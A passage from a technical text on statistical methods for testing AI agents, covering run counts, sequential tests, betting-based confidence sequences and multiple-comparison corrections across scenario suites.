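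A test with enough planned runs can still lose some of its data. In CogArena, each observation tested one pattern in one session, and 497 of the 1,560 planned observations (32%) were untestable, mostly because a session ended early or the agent gave the same answer throughout. A tester who expects such losses should plan extra runs.

Regression tests often have the same problem. Suppose a harness runs each scenario five times before and after a change, and the old version succeeds every time. If the new version fails three of its five runs, Fisher's one-sided exact test gives a p-value of 0.083. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least four runs fail, so a test of this size will rarely detect anything but a very large drop in the success rate.

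Before spending any money, a harness can check whether the planned number of runs could produce a significant result by computing the p-value of the most favourable result possible. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) made a similar calculation for a test of whether language models can predict the winners of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. It expected 33 unanimous predictions and needed about 140, so its written plan ruled out a "confirmed" verdict in advance. It reported the result as inconclusive and estimated that 140 to 180 new predictions would settle the question.

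### More runs or more tasks

The formulas above assume independent runs, such as repeated runs of one scenario or one run on each of many randomly drawn tickets. With several runs on each of several tasks, there are two sources of variation. Let B be the variance of the true pass rates between tasks, and W the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which measures variation between runs of the same task. For m randomly drawn tasks with r runs each, the variance of the observed mean is

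(B + W/r) / m

More runs per task reduce only the second term. More tasks reduce both.

Suppose 80% of tasks have a pass rate of 95% and the other 20% have a pass rate of 20%. The mean is 80%, B is 0.09 and W is 0.07. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Claim about all tasks | Claim about these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
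| 50 | 5 | 250 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.2 | 0 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

With 50 tasks, repeating runs cannot bring the standard error for a claim about all tasks below √(B/m), or 4.2 points. Running 250 different tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.5 points. For a claim about a fixed suite, the B term disappears, so enough repetition can bring the standard error as close to zero as needed.

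Compared with one run per task, repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + W/B. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) called this factor the variance ceiling in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* and measured it for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. Excluding two models with inconsistent settings, the median ceiling was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Even unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the highest ceiling. The ceilings were low because about 80% of the problems were solved in all five runs or in none.

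These models wrote each program in a single response at a low temperature, so agents may have different ceilings. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop tasks. Astra succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks and in none on the other six, which gives a ceiling of 1.08. The correlation of 0.48 in the ClawsBench pilot implies a higher ceiling of 1/0.48, or about 2.1, and the scores that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym imply a ceiling of about 2.0. The ceiling depends on the agent and the tasks, and a tester needs at least two runs per task to estimate it.

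New tasks may also cost far more than new runs, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per task as

r = √((W/B) · (cost of a task / cost of a run))

In the example above, if a task costs $20 to create and a run costs $1, the best number of runs per task is about four. If tasks are free, as with tickets from a large labelled archive, the best number is one.

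### Repetition in comparisons

When both versions run on the same tasks, B becomes the variance across tasks of the true difference between the versions. That variance can be much smaller, so repeating runs can help more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which sampling more responses per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%, which corresponds to a threefold reduction in variance.

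Repeating runs can lower the smallest detectable gain only so far. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how scores changed in 27 independent series in which a model revised its own scaffold. The smallest detectable average gain was about 6.4 points at 80% power. If every scaffold's score varied between runs as much as the one the study measured repeatedly, unlimited repeats would lower this only to 5.9 points. Detecting a 3-point gain would take 126 series. The 5.9-point limit is uncertain, because it would fall to 2.1 points if scores varied twice as much between runs.

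Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times each agent has to attempt the full benchmark of 500 tasks, for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Their formula is 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ², or about 16σ²/Δ², where Δ is the improvement and σ is the standard deviation of the score between full attempts:

| Improvement | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
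| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a one-point gain takes 18,000 individual runs per agent. The table covers only run-to-run noise on these 500 tasks, so a gain detected on them might not carry over to other software issues. A σ estimated from only a few attempts is also unreliable.

Tasks can also be related, which makes simple formulas too optimistic. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested changes to a small coding agent on tasks from about 20 repositories. Tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, so Nguyen simulated the planned test. It detected an evenly spread gain of 5.2 points about 60% of the time with 72 tasks and about 90% of the time with 200. When the gain was confined to four repositories, the test detected it only 16% of the time with 72 tasks and 25% with 200.

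### Projecting the runs an inconclusive result needs

After an inconclusive result, a harness can project how many runs a decision would take. Take the earlier example of 45 successes in 50 runs against a requirement of 85%. The simplest projection assumes that the observed rate of 90% will continue and finds the number of runs at which that rate would be enough for a pass:

n = z_α² · θ(1 − θ) / (p̂ − θ)² = 138

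A new test with 138 runs is too small. Even if the agent's true rate is exactly 90%, it has only about a 50% chance of passing, because the observed rate is about as likely to come out below 90% as above it. The earlier projection of 350 questions for AusClinBench has the same weakness. The one-agent formula gives 378 runs for a 90% chance of a pass.

The true rate may also not be 90%. The 90% interval for 45 successes in 50 runs is 81% to 95%, and the projection changes enormously within it:

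| True pass rate | Runs for a 90% chance of the correct verdict |
|---|---|
| 95% | 76 (pass) |
| 92% | 179 (pass) |
| 90% | 378 (pass) |
| 87% | 2,593 (pass) |
| 85% | No number is enough |
| 81% | 743 (fail) |

A harness should report the range of run counts instead of only "378 more runs", so that the tester can decide how many runs an answer justifies. Each count is the size of a new test and excludes the first 50 runs.

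Projections are especially optimistic when the tester picked the version because it looked good. In three rounds, Nguyen selected a modified agent that led the baseline by 1.0 to 6.2 points on a set of 48 tasks. On new tasks, the differences from the baseline were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none met the planned criterion. Sizing the next test for the smallest gain that matters is safer than sizing it for the gain just observed.

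Some testers keep adding runs until the average seems to settle. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a mistake in its own version of this rule, which was based on the point after which the running average stayed close to the final average. The running average always equals the final average at the last run, so some point always meets this condition, even if the average is still moving.

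## Stopping early, and adding runs after an inconclusive result

The run counts so far assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance and computes one verdict at the end. Testers often check results as they come in instead, stopping when the answer seems clear and adding runs when it doesn't. This can save many runs, but with an ordinary test it leads to wrong verdicts more often than α allows.

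### Why repeated checks raise the error rate

Suppose the required pass rate is 90% and the agent's true rate is exactly 90%, so any fail verdict is wrong. The tester runs the agent in batches of ten, up to 50 runs. After each batch, the tester applies an exact one-sided test to all the runs so far and fails the agent if the p-value is at most 5%. The binomial formula gives these error rates:

| Runs so far | Failures needed for a fail verdict | Wrong fails if this were the only check | Wrong fails at this check or earlier |
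|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 7 | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| 40 | 8 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 7.8% |

Each of the five checks has less than a 5% chance of wrongly failing the agent. But a chance run of bad results at any one of them is enough to fail it, so the whole procedure wrongly fails the agent 7.8% of the time, about three times as often as a single test after 50 runs.

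Adding runs after an inconclusive result is the same procedure as stopping early, even if the tester never planned it. A tester who adds ten runs because the first ten were inconclusive would have stopped at ten if the verdict had been clear, so each extra check adds another chance of a wrong verdict. Wrong passes also become more common. An agent whose true success rate is just below 90% passes at one of these five checks 6.0% of the time, compared with 3.4% for a single test after 50 runs.

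The false positive rate keeps growing with the number of checks. Patra and Jha simulated studies comparing two groups that did not differ, and with 100 checks at an unadjusted 5% threshold, 37.6% of the studies ended in a false positive. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who watches the p-value continuously will eventually reject any true null hypothesis, so the rate approaches 100%.

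Some teams discard the old runs and repeat the whole test until it passes, as developers often do with unreliable software tests. If a bad agent has a 5% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for five attempts and 40% for ten. The chance rises faster with a weak test. If passing requires at least 8 successes in 10 runs, an agent that succeeds on 70% of runs has a 38% chance of passing each attempt and a 76% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

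The simplest remedy is to divide α in advance. A tester who allows for one repeat with new runs can use a limit of 2.5% for each test, which keeps the total at or below 5%. This makes a second attempt legitimate, but the tester still can't stop either test early.

### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, allows a check after every run. It compares two specific pass rates. In Bhardwaj's version for agents, these are the required rate θ and a lower rate, θ − δ. With θ = 90% and δ = 10 percentage points, the null hypothesis is a pass rate of 90% and the alternative is 80%. The error limit α, set to 5%, limits the chance of failing an agent with a 90% pass rate, and β, set to 10%, limits the chance of passing one with an 80% pass rate.

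After each run, the tester adds a number to a running total. The number is the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome is for an 80% agent than for a 90% agent:

success: ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118

failure: ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693

The total is called the log-likelihood ratio. It falls when the runs fit a 90% agent better and rises when they fit an 80% agent better. Testing continues until the total crosses one of two boundaries:

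pass at or below ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.251

fail at or above ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.890

Here is a test in which the agent fails twice:

| Runs | Outcome | Running total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 8 successes | −0.94 | Continue |
| 9 | Failure | −0.25 | Continue |
| 10 to 14 | 5 successes | −0.84 | Continue |
| 15 | Failure | −0.14 | Continue |
| 16 to 32 | 17 successes | −2.15 | Continue |
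| 33 | Success | −2.26 | Pass |

One failure cancels nearly six successes. An agent that never fails passes after 20 runs, because 19 successes bring the total only to −2.24, which is short of the pass threshold. An agent that fails once along the way needs 26 runs to pass. Five failures in a row are enough for a fail verdict.

The boundaries limit the errors because the total measures how much more likely the observed sequence is for an 80% agent than for a 90% agent. Every sequence that ends in a fail is at least 18 times as likely for an 80% agent, so a 90% agent's overall chance of failing is at most 1/18 of an 80% agent's, and therefore at most 5.6%. This is slightly above 5% because Wald's boundaries meet the limits α and β only approximately, although Bhardwaj states them as exact. A tester who needs strict limits can use ln β = −2.30 and ln(1/α) = 3.00 as the boundaries instead. With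 these, an unbroken series of successes still passes after 20 runs.

### How long the test takes

The expected number of runs is the average final total divided by the average change per run. For a 90% agent, the average change is 0.9 × (−0.118) + 0.1 × 0.693 = −0.0367. The test ends near the pass boundary about 95% of the time and near the fail boundary about 5% of the time, so the average final total is about −1.99 and the expected number of runs is −1.99 / −0.0367 ≈ 54. For an 80% agent, the average change is +0.0444 and the average final total is about 2.38, which also gives 54 runs. The true average number of runs is slightly higher in both cases because the total usually lands a little beyond the boundary.

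Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 runs for the same settings. The first number is close, but the second is far too low, and the formula printed just above it gives 54. A fixed-size test needs about 102 runs, so the sequential test saves nearly half of them on average, whichever of the two rates is true. No other test with the same error rates has a lower expected number of runs at either rate.

Counting parallel runs in the order they finish can ruin these error rates, because fast runs are counted first. Suppose successful runs take two minutes, failing runs take ten, and the harness starts 30 runs at once of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. After five minutes, only successful runs have finished. There are at least 20 of them 97% of the time, which is enough to pass, so the harness passes a bad agent almost every time. To avoid this, the tester has to count runs in the order they started and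 wait for slow ones.

### Pass rates between the two hypotheses

The error limits cover agents at 90% or above and agents at 80% or below. Between those rates, the test still returns a pass or a fail if it runs long enough, but neither error rate has a useful limit. At a true rate of about 85.5%, the average change per run is zero, so the total moves up and down at random until it reaches a boundary. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 80 runs and a 56% chance of passing. An agent at 88%, which falls short of the requirement, passes about 84% of the time.

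A pass from this test is therefore weaker than a pass from the fixed-sample rule, which requires evidence that the agent reaches θ. The sequential pass is evidence only that the agent's success rate is above 80%. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is 86%. A tester who needs evidence of at least 90% can raise the two hypothesized rates, for example to 90% and 95%, and make the lower rate the null hypothesis. With α still at 5% and β at 10%, the earliest possible pass then comes after 54 runs, all successful.

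Some tests also run much longer than average, so a harness needs a cap on the number of runs. A test that reaches the cap between the boundaries has no verdict, which brings back the inconclusive result. Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 runs per scenario for automated release checks. With hypotheses of 90% and 80%, the exact probabilities are:

| True pass rate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
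| 90% | 26.5% | 72.3% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 2.7% | 70.8% | 26.6% |

The cap makes wrong verdicts rarer, but about seven in ten tests end without a decision. Bhardwaj considers 30 runs adequate for detecting drops of 15 points or more. However, when the hypotheses are pass rates of 90% and 75%, the capped test returns a fail verdict for an agent with a 75% pass rate only 58% of the time, compared with the roughly 90% implied by β = 10%.

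### What the 78% saving measured

Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% at the same error rates, from the 100 that a fixed-size test always used to 22. The experiment repeated each of ten pairings of model and scenario 25 times, and the number of runs in the sequential test had a standard deviation of zero.

The standard deviation is zero because every run succeeded. With no failures, the total falls by the same amount after each run, so the number of runs needed to cross the pass boundary can be calculated in advance by division, like the 20 runs above. The result confirms that an agent that never fails passes quickly. The experiment did not test error control, because no agent had a lower pass rate that the test could have missed, and no failure pushed the total towards a wrong fail. An agent that sometimes fails needs more runs, about 54 on average in the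 90% example.

The release procedure in the same paper loses the guarantee in another way. It uses the SPRT to decide when to stop, but then discards the SPRT's verdict and applies the fixed-sample regression rule to the runs. That rule's error rates are calculated for a number of runs chosen in advance. The rule also requires high power for a pass, so an agent whose test stops after 20 straight successes would usually get an inconclusive verdict.

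An optional "warm start" is riskier still. To save runs, it starts the total at a value computed from earlier runs, possibly of an older version. Bhardwaj estimates that misleading old runs could raise the 5% error rate to 37% in the worst case, but the rate can go even higher. The starting value equals the total that the old runs would have produced, so if an old version succeeded in 20 out of 20 runs, the test starts at −2.36, already past the pass boundary. The new version then passes without being run, whatever its pass rate.

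### Planned interim looks

Checking after every run is awkward when runs execute in large batches. Group sequential tests, which are common in clinical trials, use a few planned checks instead. Each check is stricter, so that the total error rate is at most α.

In the 90% example above, the tester only needs to require six failures instead of five after 20 runs, and nine instead of eight after 40. This lowers the chance of a wrong fail over all five checks from 7.8% to 4.99%. These cut-offs come from the binomial formula, not a normal approximation.

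For larger samples, the usual methods use a normal approximation. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every check. With five equally spaced checks and a two-sided α of 5%, each check needs a p-value below about 0.016. To keep 90% power, the maximum number of runs must rise by about 21%, but tests of clearly different agents usually stop well before the maximum. The O'Brien-Fleming method is very strict at the first checks and close to an ordinary test at the last, so it adds only about 3% to the maximum but stops early less often.

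Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to recorded results of 206 models that process images and text. They started with 600 examples and added 100 at a time until a chosen condition held. The condition could be a significant difference, a score clearly above or below a threshold, a narrow enough interval, or futility, meaning that a useful difference had become unlikely.

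An interval of ±2.5 points around a model's score took 20% of the benchmark's examples, ±2 points took about 30%, and ±1.5 points took about half. These savings come mostly from accepting less precision than the full benchmark provides. A tester who knew that ±2.5 points was enough could have achieved much of the same saving with a smaller fixed sample, although the right size varies between models.

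The savings are more informative for comparisons, where the size of the difference isn't known beforehand. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of models. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the sequential test usually saved at least 60% of the examples, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. The test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Part of that advantage comes from using more data, since the sequential test could continue to the end of the benchmark.

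The method requires the tester to fix the number of checks in advance. Arviv and colleagues write that a user can stop for any reason without losing the guarantee, which is true at the planned checks. But a tester whose final planned check is inconclusive can't add another and keep the guarantee. They also list independent observations and an approximately normal test statistic among their assumptions. Normality is doubtful for small batches of runs when the agent nearly always succeeds.

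### Betting against a pass rate

A newer family of tests has no planned end. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis before each run. The bets have no expected profit if the hypothesis is true, so a large profit is evidence that it is false.

Take the null hypothesis that the agent's pass rate is at least 90%. The tester suspects 80% and sets the bets accordingly. A success multiplies the money by 0.80/0.90 = 0.889, and a failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.10 = 2. If the true rate is 90%, the expected multiplier is

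0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1

so the game is fair, and at any higher rate the tester loses money on average. Suppose the first eight runs of an agent go badly:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Money | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.56 | 7.11 | 6.32 | 5.62 | 11.24 | 22.47 |

The test rejects the null hypothesis when the money reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The agent therefore fails after the eighth run. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) uses as its basis. In a fair or losing game that starts with one unit, the probability of ever reaching c units is at most 1/c. If a player could reach 20 units more than one time in 20, stopping there would leave them with more than one unit on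 average, which a fair game doesn't allow.

The error limit covers every possible stopping point, so a tester with an inconclusive result can pause after run 6 with 5.62 units of money, decide a week later to continue, and resume from 5.62. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value, and the sequence of amounts an e-process. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 checks, a test of this kind gave false positives in 2.2% of studies, compared with 37.6% for the unadjusted p-value.

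The money in this example is the exponential of Wald's running total, but unlike in Wald's test, the tester keeps betting when the agent looks good. To reach a pass verdict, the tester keeps a second account for bets against the hypothesis that the pass rate is at most 90%. If those bets assume a rate of 95%, a success multiplies the money in that account by 1.056 and a failure halves it, so the fastest possible pass takes 56 successes in a row.

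Because the tester may stop at any time, the test requires more evidence at each point. After 100 runs, an ordinary exact test fails the agent at 16 failures, while the first betting account fails it at 19. The expected number of runs is roughly the logarithm of the target divided by the average growth per run. For an 80% agent this is ln(20)/0.0444, or about 67 runs, compared with 54 for the SPRT, which saves runs by accepting a 10% chance of a wrong pass.

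A valid test can also be useless. If a tester never bets, their wealth stays at one unit, so the test makes no errors only because it never reaches a verdict. Polson and colleagues therefore treat validity and efficiency as separate properties. Ville's inequality guarantees validity for any bets placed before the outcomes are known, but efficiency depends on choosing the bets well.

The tester can even choose the next scenario based on earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use this to search for groups of inputs on which an AI system performs badly, and in some of their experiments 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. However, a tester who searches for hard cases this way can find out whether weak spots exist but can't estimate the agent's average pass rate from the results.

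### Confidence sequences

The same idea gives an interval that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The tester bets against every possible pass rate, with a separate account for each, and keeps the rates whose accounts are still below 1/α. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes this construction, which is called a confidence sequence. For α = 5%, the probability that the interval ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only if the number of runs was chosen in advance.

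The bets need a guess about the true rate, and a simple option is to spread the money evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. After k successes in n runs, the account that bets against a pass rate p then holds

1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

For 45 successes in 50 runs, this is below 20 for every p between 71.2% and 98.4%, so that range is the confidence sequence's interval. It is about 1.5 times as wide as the exact interval for a single planned look, which is 78.2% to 96.7%.

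The difference matters most when an agent is only slightly better than required. Suppose the requirement is 85% and the observed rate stays at 90%. An ordinary 95% interval lies above 85% after about 200 runs, but this confidence sequence needs about 600. Concentrating the bets on a true rate of 90% would reduce that to about 275, but would slow progress if the true rate is something else. A tester who is sure to look only once, or at a few planned points, would waste runs by using a confidence sequence.

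Better bets can recover some of the lost efficiency. Hsu and Shekhar use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly, and use those predictions to choose the next question. The interval stays valid even if the predictions are wrong. On some of their datasets, though, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more complex rules. *CELEUS* (2026) also combines predictions with e-processes, and stops evaluating a language model once the interval is narrow enough.

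*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence sequences to give a three-way verdict for programs that repeatedly revise themselves. In each round, the method compares several new versions with the current one and either accepts one that improves enough, concludes that none does, or returns "undecided" when the budget runs out. All rounds share a single α, so each extra round doesn't add another 5% chance of a wrong verdict. In six recorded series in which a small model rewrote its own instructions, the method decided every round after reading an average of 19.4% of the possible results, and no verdict was wrong.

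That guarantee applies to each version's results on a fixed set of tasks, with one recorded run per task. It covers the uncertainty from reading only some of those results, but not the variation between reruns, so a version could correctly win the round and still have a lower long-run pass rate than a version it beat.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that uses a different stopping rule. After each batch, optstop computes a Bayesian credible interval for the score and stops when the interval is narrow enough. The default is a 97% interval, and the tests used a maximum width of 5 points. The package can stop repeating a single question or stop a whole group of questions. A second rule ends the test if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

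Pilditch tested early stopping in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten repetitions. Every evaluation ran in full, and the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut 57% to 97% of the runs, and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. For pass-or-fail scores, it would have cut 59% to 84% of the runs.

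The early estimates were close to the final ones, but these results don't establish an error rate for verdicts. Pilditch calls the width a precision target rather than an accuracy guarantee. In a simulation of the package's model for pass-or-fail scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

A precise estimate and a verdict with a limited error rate are different goals. If the requirement is 90%, an interval of 88% to 92% is precise, but the verdict is inconclusive. If the requirement is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 10 of 30 runs clearly fails, although its 95% interval is 36 points wide. A tester who waits for a narrow interval would stop too soon in the first case and do unnecessary runs in the second.

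The package is more cautious when the observed score is below 1%, because a single success at a dangerous task can matter a great deal, but it has no such safeguard near 100%, where a release test has to find rare failures. In a simple model with a uniform prior, 68 successes in a row are enough to narrow the 97% interval to less than 5 points. A failure rate of 4% would still be plausible, which may be far too high for an agent that issues refunds.

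Pilditch justifies stopping at any time with the principle that a Bayesian posterior depends only on the data and the prior, not on the reason for stopping. The principle is correct, and if the prior is right, a Bayesian verdict rule limits the share of passing agents that fall short of the requirement, however often the tester checks. But for a particular agent just below the requirement, each additional check raises the chance of a wrong pass, much as it does with ordinary p-values.

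### What each method requires in advance

| Method | Fixed before the first run | When the tester may stop | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary test | θ, α and the number of runs | At the end | Wrong verdicts |
| Repeated tests on new runs | The same, plus the number of tests and each one's share of α | After any test | Wrong verdicts over all tests |
| SPRT | Two pass rates, α, β and any cap on runs | When the total crosses a boundary or reaches the cap | Wrong verdicts at the two rates and beyond them |
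| Group sequential test | θ or δ, α, and the number and strictness of the checks | At any planned check | Wrong verdicts over all planned checks |
| Betting test or confidence sequence | The hypothesis, α and the rule for placing bets | At any time | Wrong verdicts at any stopping point |
| Credible-interval width | The prior, the credible level and the maximum width | When the interval is narrow enough | The width of the interval, not wrong verdicts |

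For a scenario where a 90% pass rate is good and 80% is clearly bad, the SPRT usually needs the fewest runs. Group sequential tests suit runs done in large batches, and betting tests suit a team that can't say in advance how long it will keep testing.

None of these methods can repair an ordinary test that has already used its full α and ended inconclusively. The tester can still do a second test on new runs and report both results. If each test has a 5% limit on wrong passes, the limit for the two together is 10%, and the tester should report that figure.

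## Combining many scenarios into one verdict

A release usually depends on a whole suite of scenarios, so the harness has to turn dozens of verdicts into one. Bhardwaj uses a common rule:

- fail if any scenario fails
- pass if every scenario passes
- inconclusive otherwise

Error rates that are small for one scenario add up over a suite. Suppose an agent only just meets the requirement in each of 50 independent scenarios. With 95% intervals, each scenario has about a 2.5% chance of a wrong fail, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72%. A better agent rarely fails by mistake, but even if it has a 90% chance of passing each scenario, it passes all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

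| Scenarios | At least one wrong fail, at 2.5% each | All scenarios pass, at 90% each | Wrong suite pass, at 2.5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 90% | At most 2.5% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 59% | At most 2.5% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 35% | At most 2.5% |
| 50 | 71.8% | 0.5% | At most 2.5% |

### Why only fails need a correction

The last column doesn't grow because a suite pass is wrong only if at least one scenario really falls short. The suite can pass only if that scenario passes its own test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time, however many other scenarios there are. If two independent scenarios fall short, the chance that both pass by luck is below 0.1%.

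A suite fails if any one of its scenarios fails, so each added scenario raises the chance of a wrong suite fail. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of scenarios. To keep the chance of a wrong suite fail below 5%, the correction limits the chance of a wrong fail in each of the 50 scenarios to 0.1%. If the required pass rate is 90% and the agent passes 80% of runs, this raises the number of runs needed per scenario from 102 to 208.

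*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) proves the same asymmetry for product changes at Spotify. A change must improve at least one success metric, and the tests of those metrics split α. The change also must not worsen any "guardrail" metric by more than a set margin. Each guardrail test can use the full α, but the guardrails need a correction to β because a good change has to pass all of them.

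For a suite of 50 scenarios to have a 90% chance of passing, each scenario needs 99.8% power, because dividing the 10% β by 50 leaves 0.2% per scenario. With a required pass rate of 85%, a true pass rate of 95% and an α of 2.5%, this raises the number of runs given by the one-agent formula from 96 per scenario to 176.

Running more trials is a better way to recover the lost power than loosening α. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) recommends a larger trial for drugs that must work on two separate measures. With 80% power on each of two independent measures, a trial succeeds only 64% of the time. Some people have suggested raising α from 5% to 6% or 7% to compensate, but the guidance rejects this because it weakens the evidence on each measure. The same reasoning applies to an agent that must handle both refunds and cancellations.

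Bhardwaj recommends a correction for suites but doesn't say to apply it only to fails. A harness that widened every interval from 95% to 99.9% would also make passing harder, for no benefit. With 50 runs and a requirement of 85%, passing would become impossible, since even 50 successes give a lower Wilson limit of 82%. Under Bhardwaj's regression rule, the correction would instead make passing easier, because the rule passes a version when the p-value is α or more. With α at 0.1%, a scenario with a p-value of 0.002, which is strong evidence of a drop, could pass if the test had enough power. The tester should therefore set separate thresholds for passing and failing.

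### Holm's procedure and the false discovery rate

After a suite fails, Holm's procedure can identify more of the responsible scenarios than Bonferroni's while keeping the same limit on errors. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, where m is the number of scenarios, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

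Suppose five scenarios give the p-values below, where each null hypothesis is that the agent meets the requirement, and α is 5%:

| Scenario | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

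With the Bonferroni correction, only scenario A fails. With Holm's, A and B fail, and the procedure stops at C because its p-value of 0.020 is above the threshold of 0.0167. Without a correction, A to D would all fail.

The later limits can be looser because each rejection leaves fewer scenarios that could still produce a mistake. If m₀ of the scenarios are really fine, Holm can reject at most m − m₀ others before it wrongly rejects one of these, so the limit at that point is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls below α/m₀ is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. This argument doesn't require the scenarios to be independent.

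Bonferroni and Holm give the same suite verdict, because it depends only on whether the smallest p-value is below α/m. Holm's advantage is that it can identify more of the broken scenarios.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls a different quantity, the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged scenarios that are actually fine. It finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most jα/m, then flags the j scenarios with the smallest p-values. Here it flags A, B and C. The guarantee holds when scenarios are independent and under some kinds of positive correlation.

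Holm suits cases where flagging a scenario has a serious consequence, such as disabling a tool, because it limits the chance of wrongly flagging even one. Controlling the false discovery rate suits cases where flags are leads to investigate. If engineers will read the logs of every flagged scenario in a suite of 200, one false lead in 20 wastes little of their time, and a stricter method would miss real problems. For independent scenarios, either method also keeps the chance of wrongly failing the suite at 5%, because a suite fail is wrong only when every scenario is fine, and in that case any flag is a false discovery.

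Both methods need the p-values of every scenario tested. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, therefore corrects across all comparisons, including those the user might not have reported.

These corrections can be too strict when the comparisons share data. A team that tries eight models with five prompts on the same tickets has 40 candidates and 780 possible pairs, and the results of those comparisons are strongly correlated. When there are at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure for such cases, which estimates the correlation by resampling the data.

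### Testing the suite mean

Another option is to replace the 50 tests with one test of the mean pass rate. This requires a standard error that allows for several runs of the same scenario being alike. If a scenario's runs have a correlation of ρ with each other and there are r of them, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent runs by the factor

1 + ρ(r − 1)

which survey statisticians call the design effect. With the correlation of 0.48 from the ClawsBench pilot and five runs per task, the factor is 2.9, and its square root is the widening of 1.7 reported earlier. With 20 runs, the interval has to be 3.2 times as wide.

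Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which don't need an estimate of ρ. If s is the result of one run, s̄ the overall mean and n the total number of runs, then the standard error is approximately

(1/n) · √( Σ over scenarios of (Σ over runs of (s − s̄))² )

The formula adds up the deviations within each scenario before squaring. Deviations in the same direction reinforce each other, while unrelated ones mostly cancel. To compare two versions, the tester applies the same formula to the differences between them.

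A group can also include more than one scenario. For example, ten scenarios that share one customer database belong in the same group. In Miller's data, clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages.

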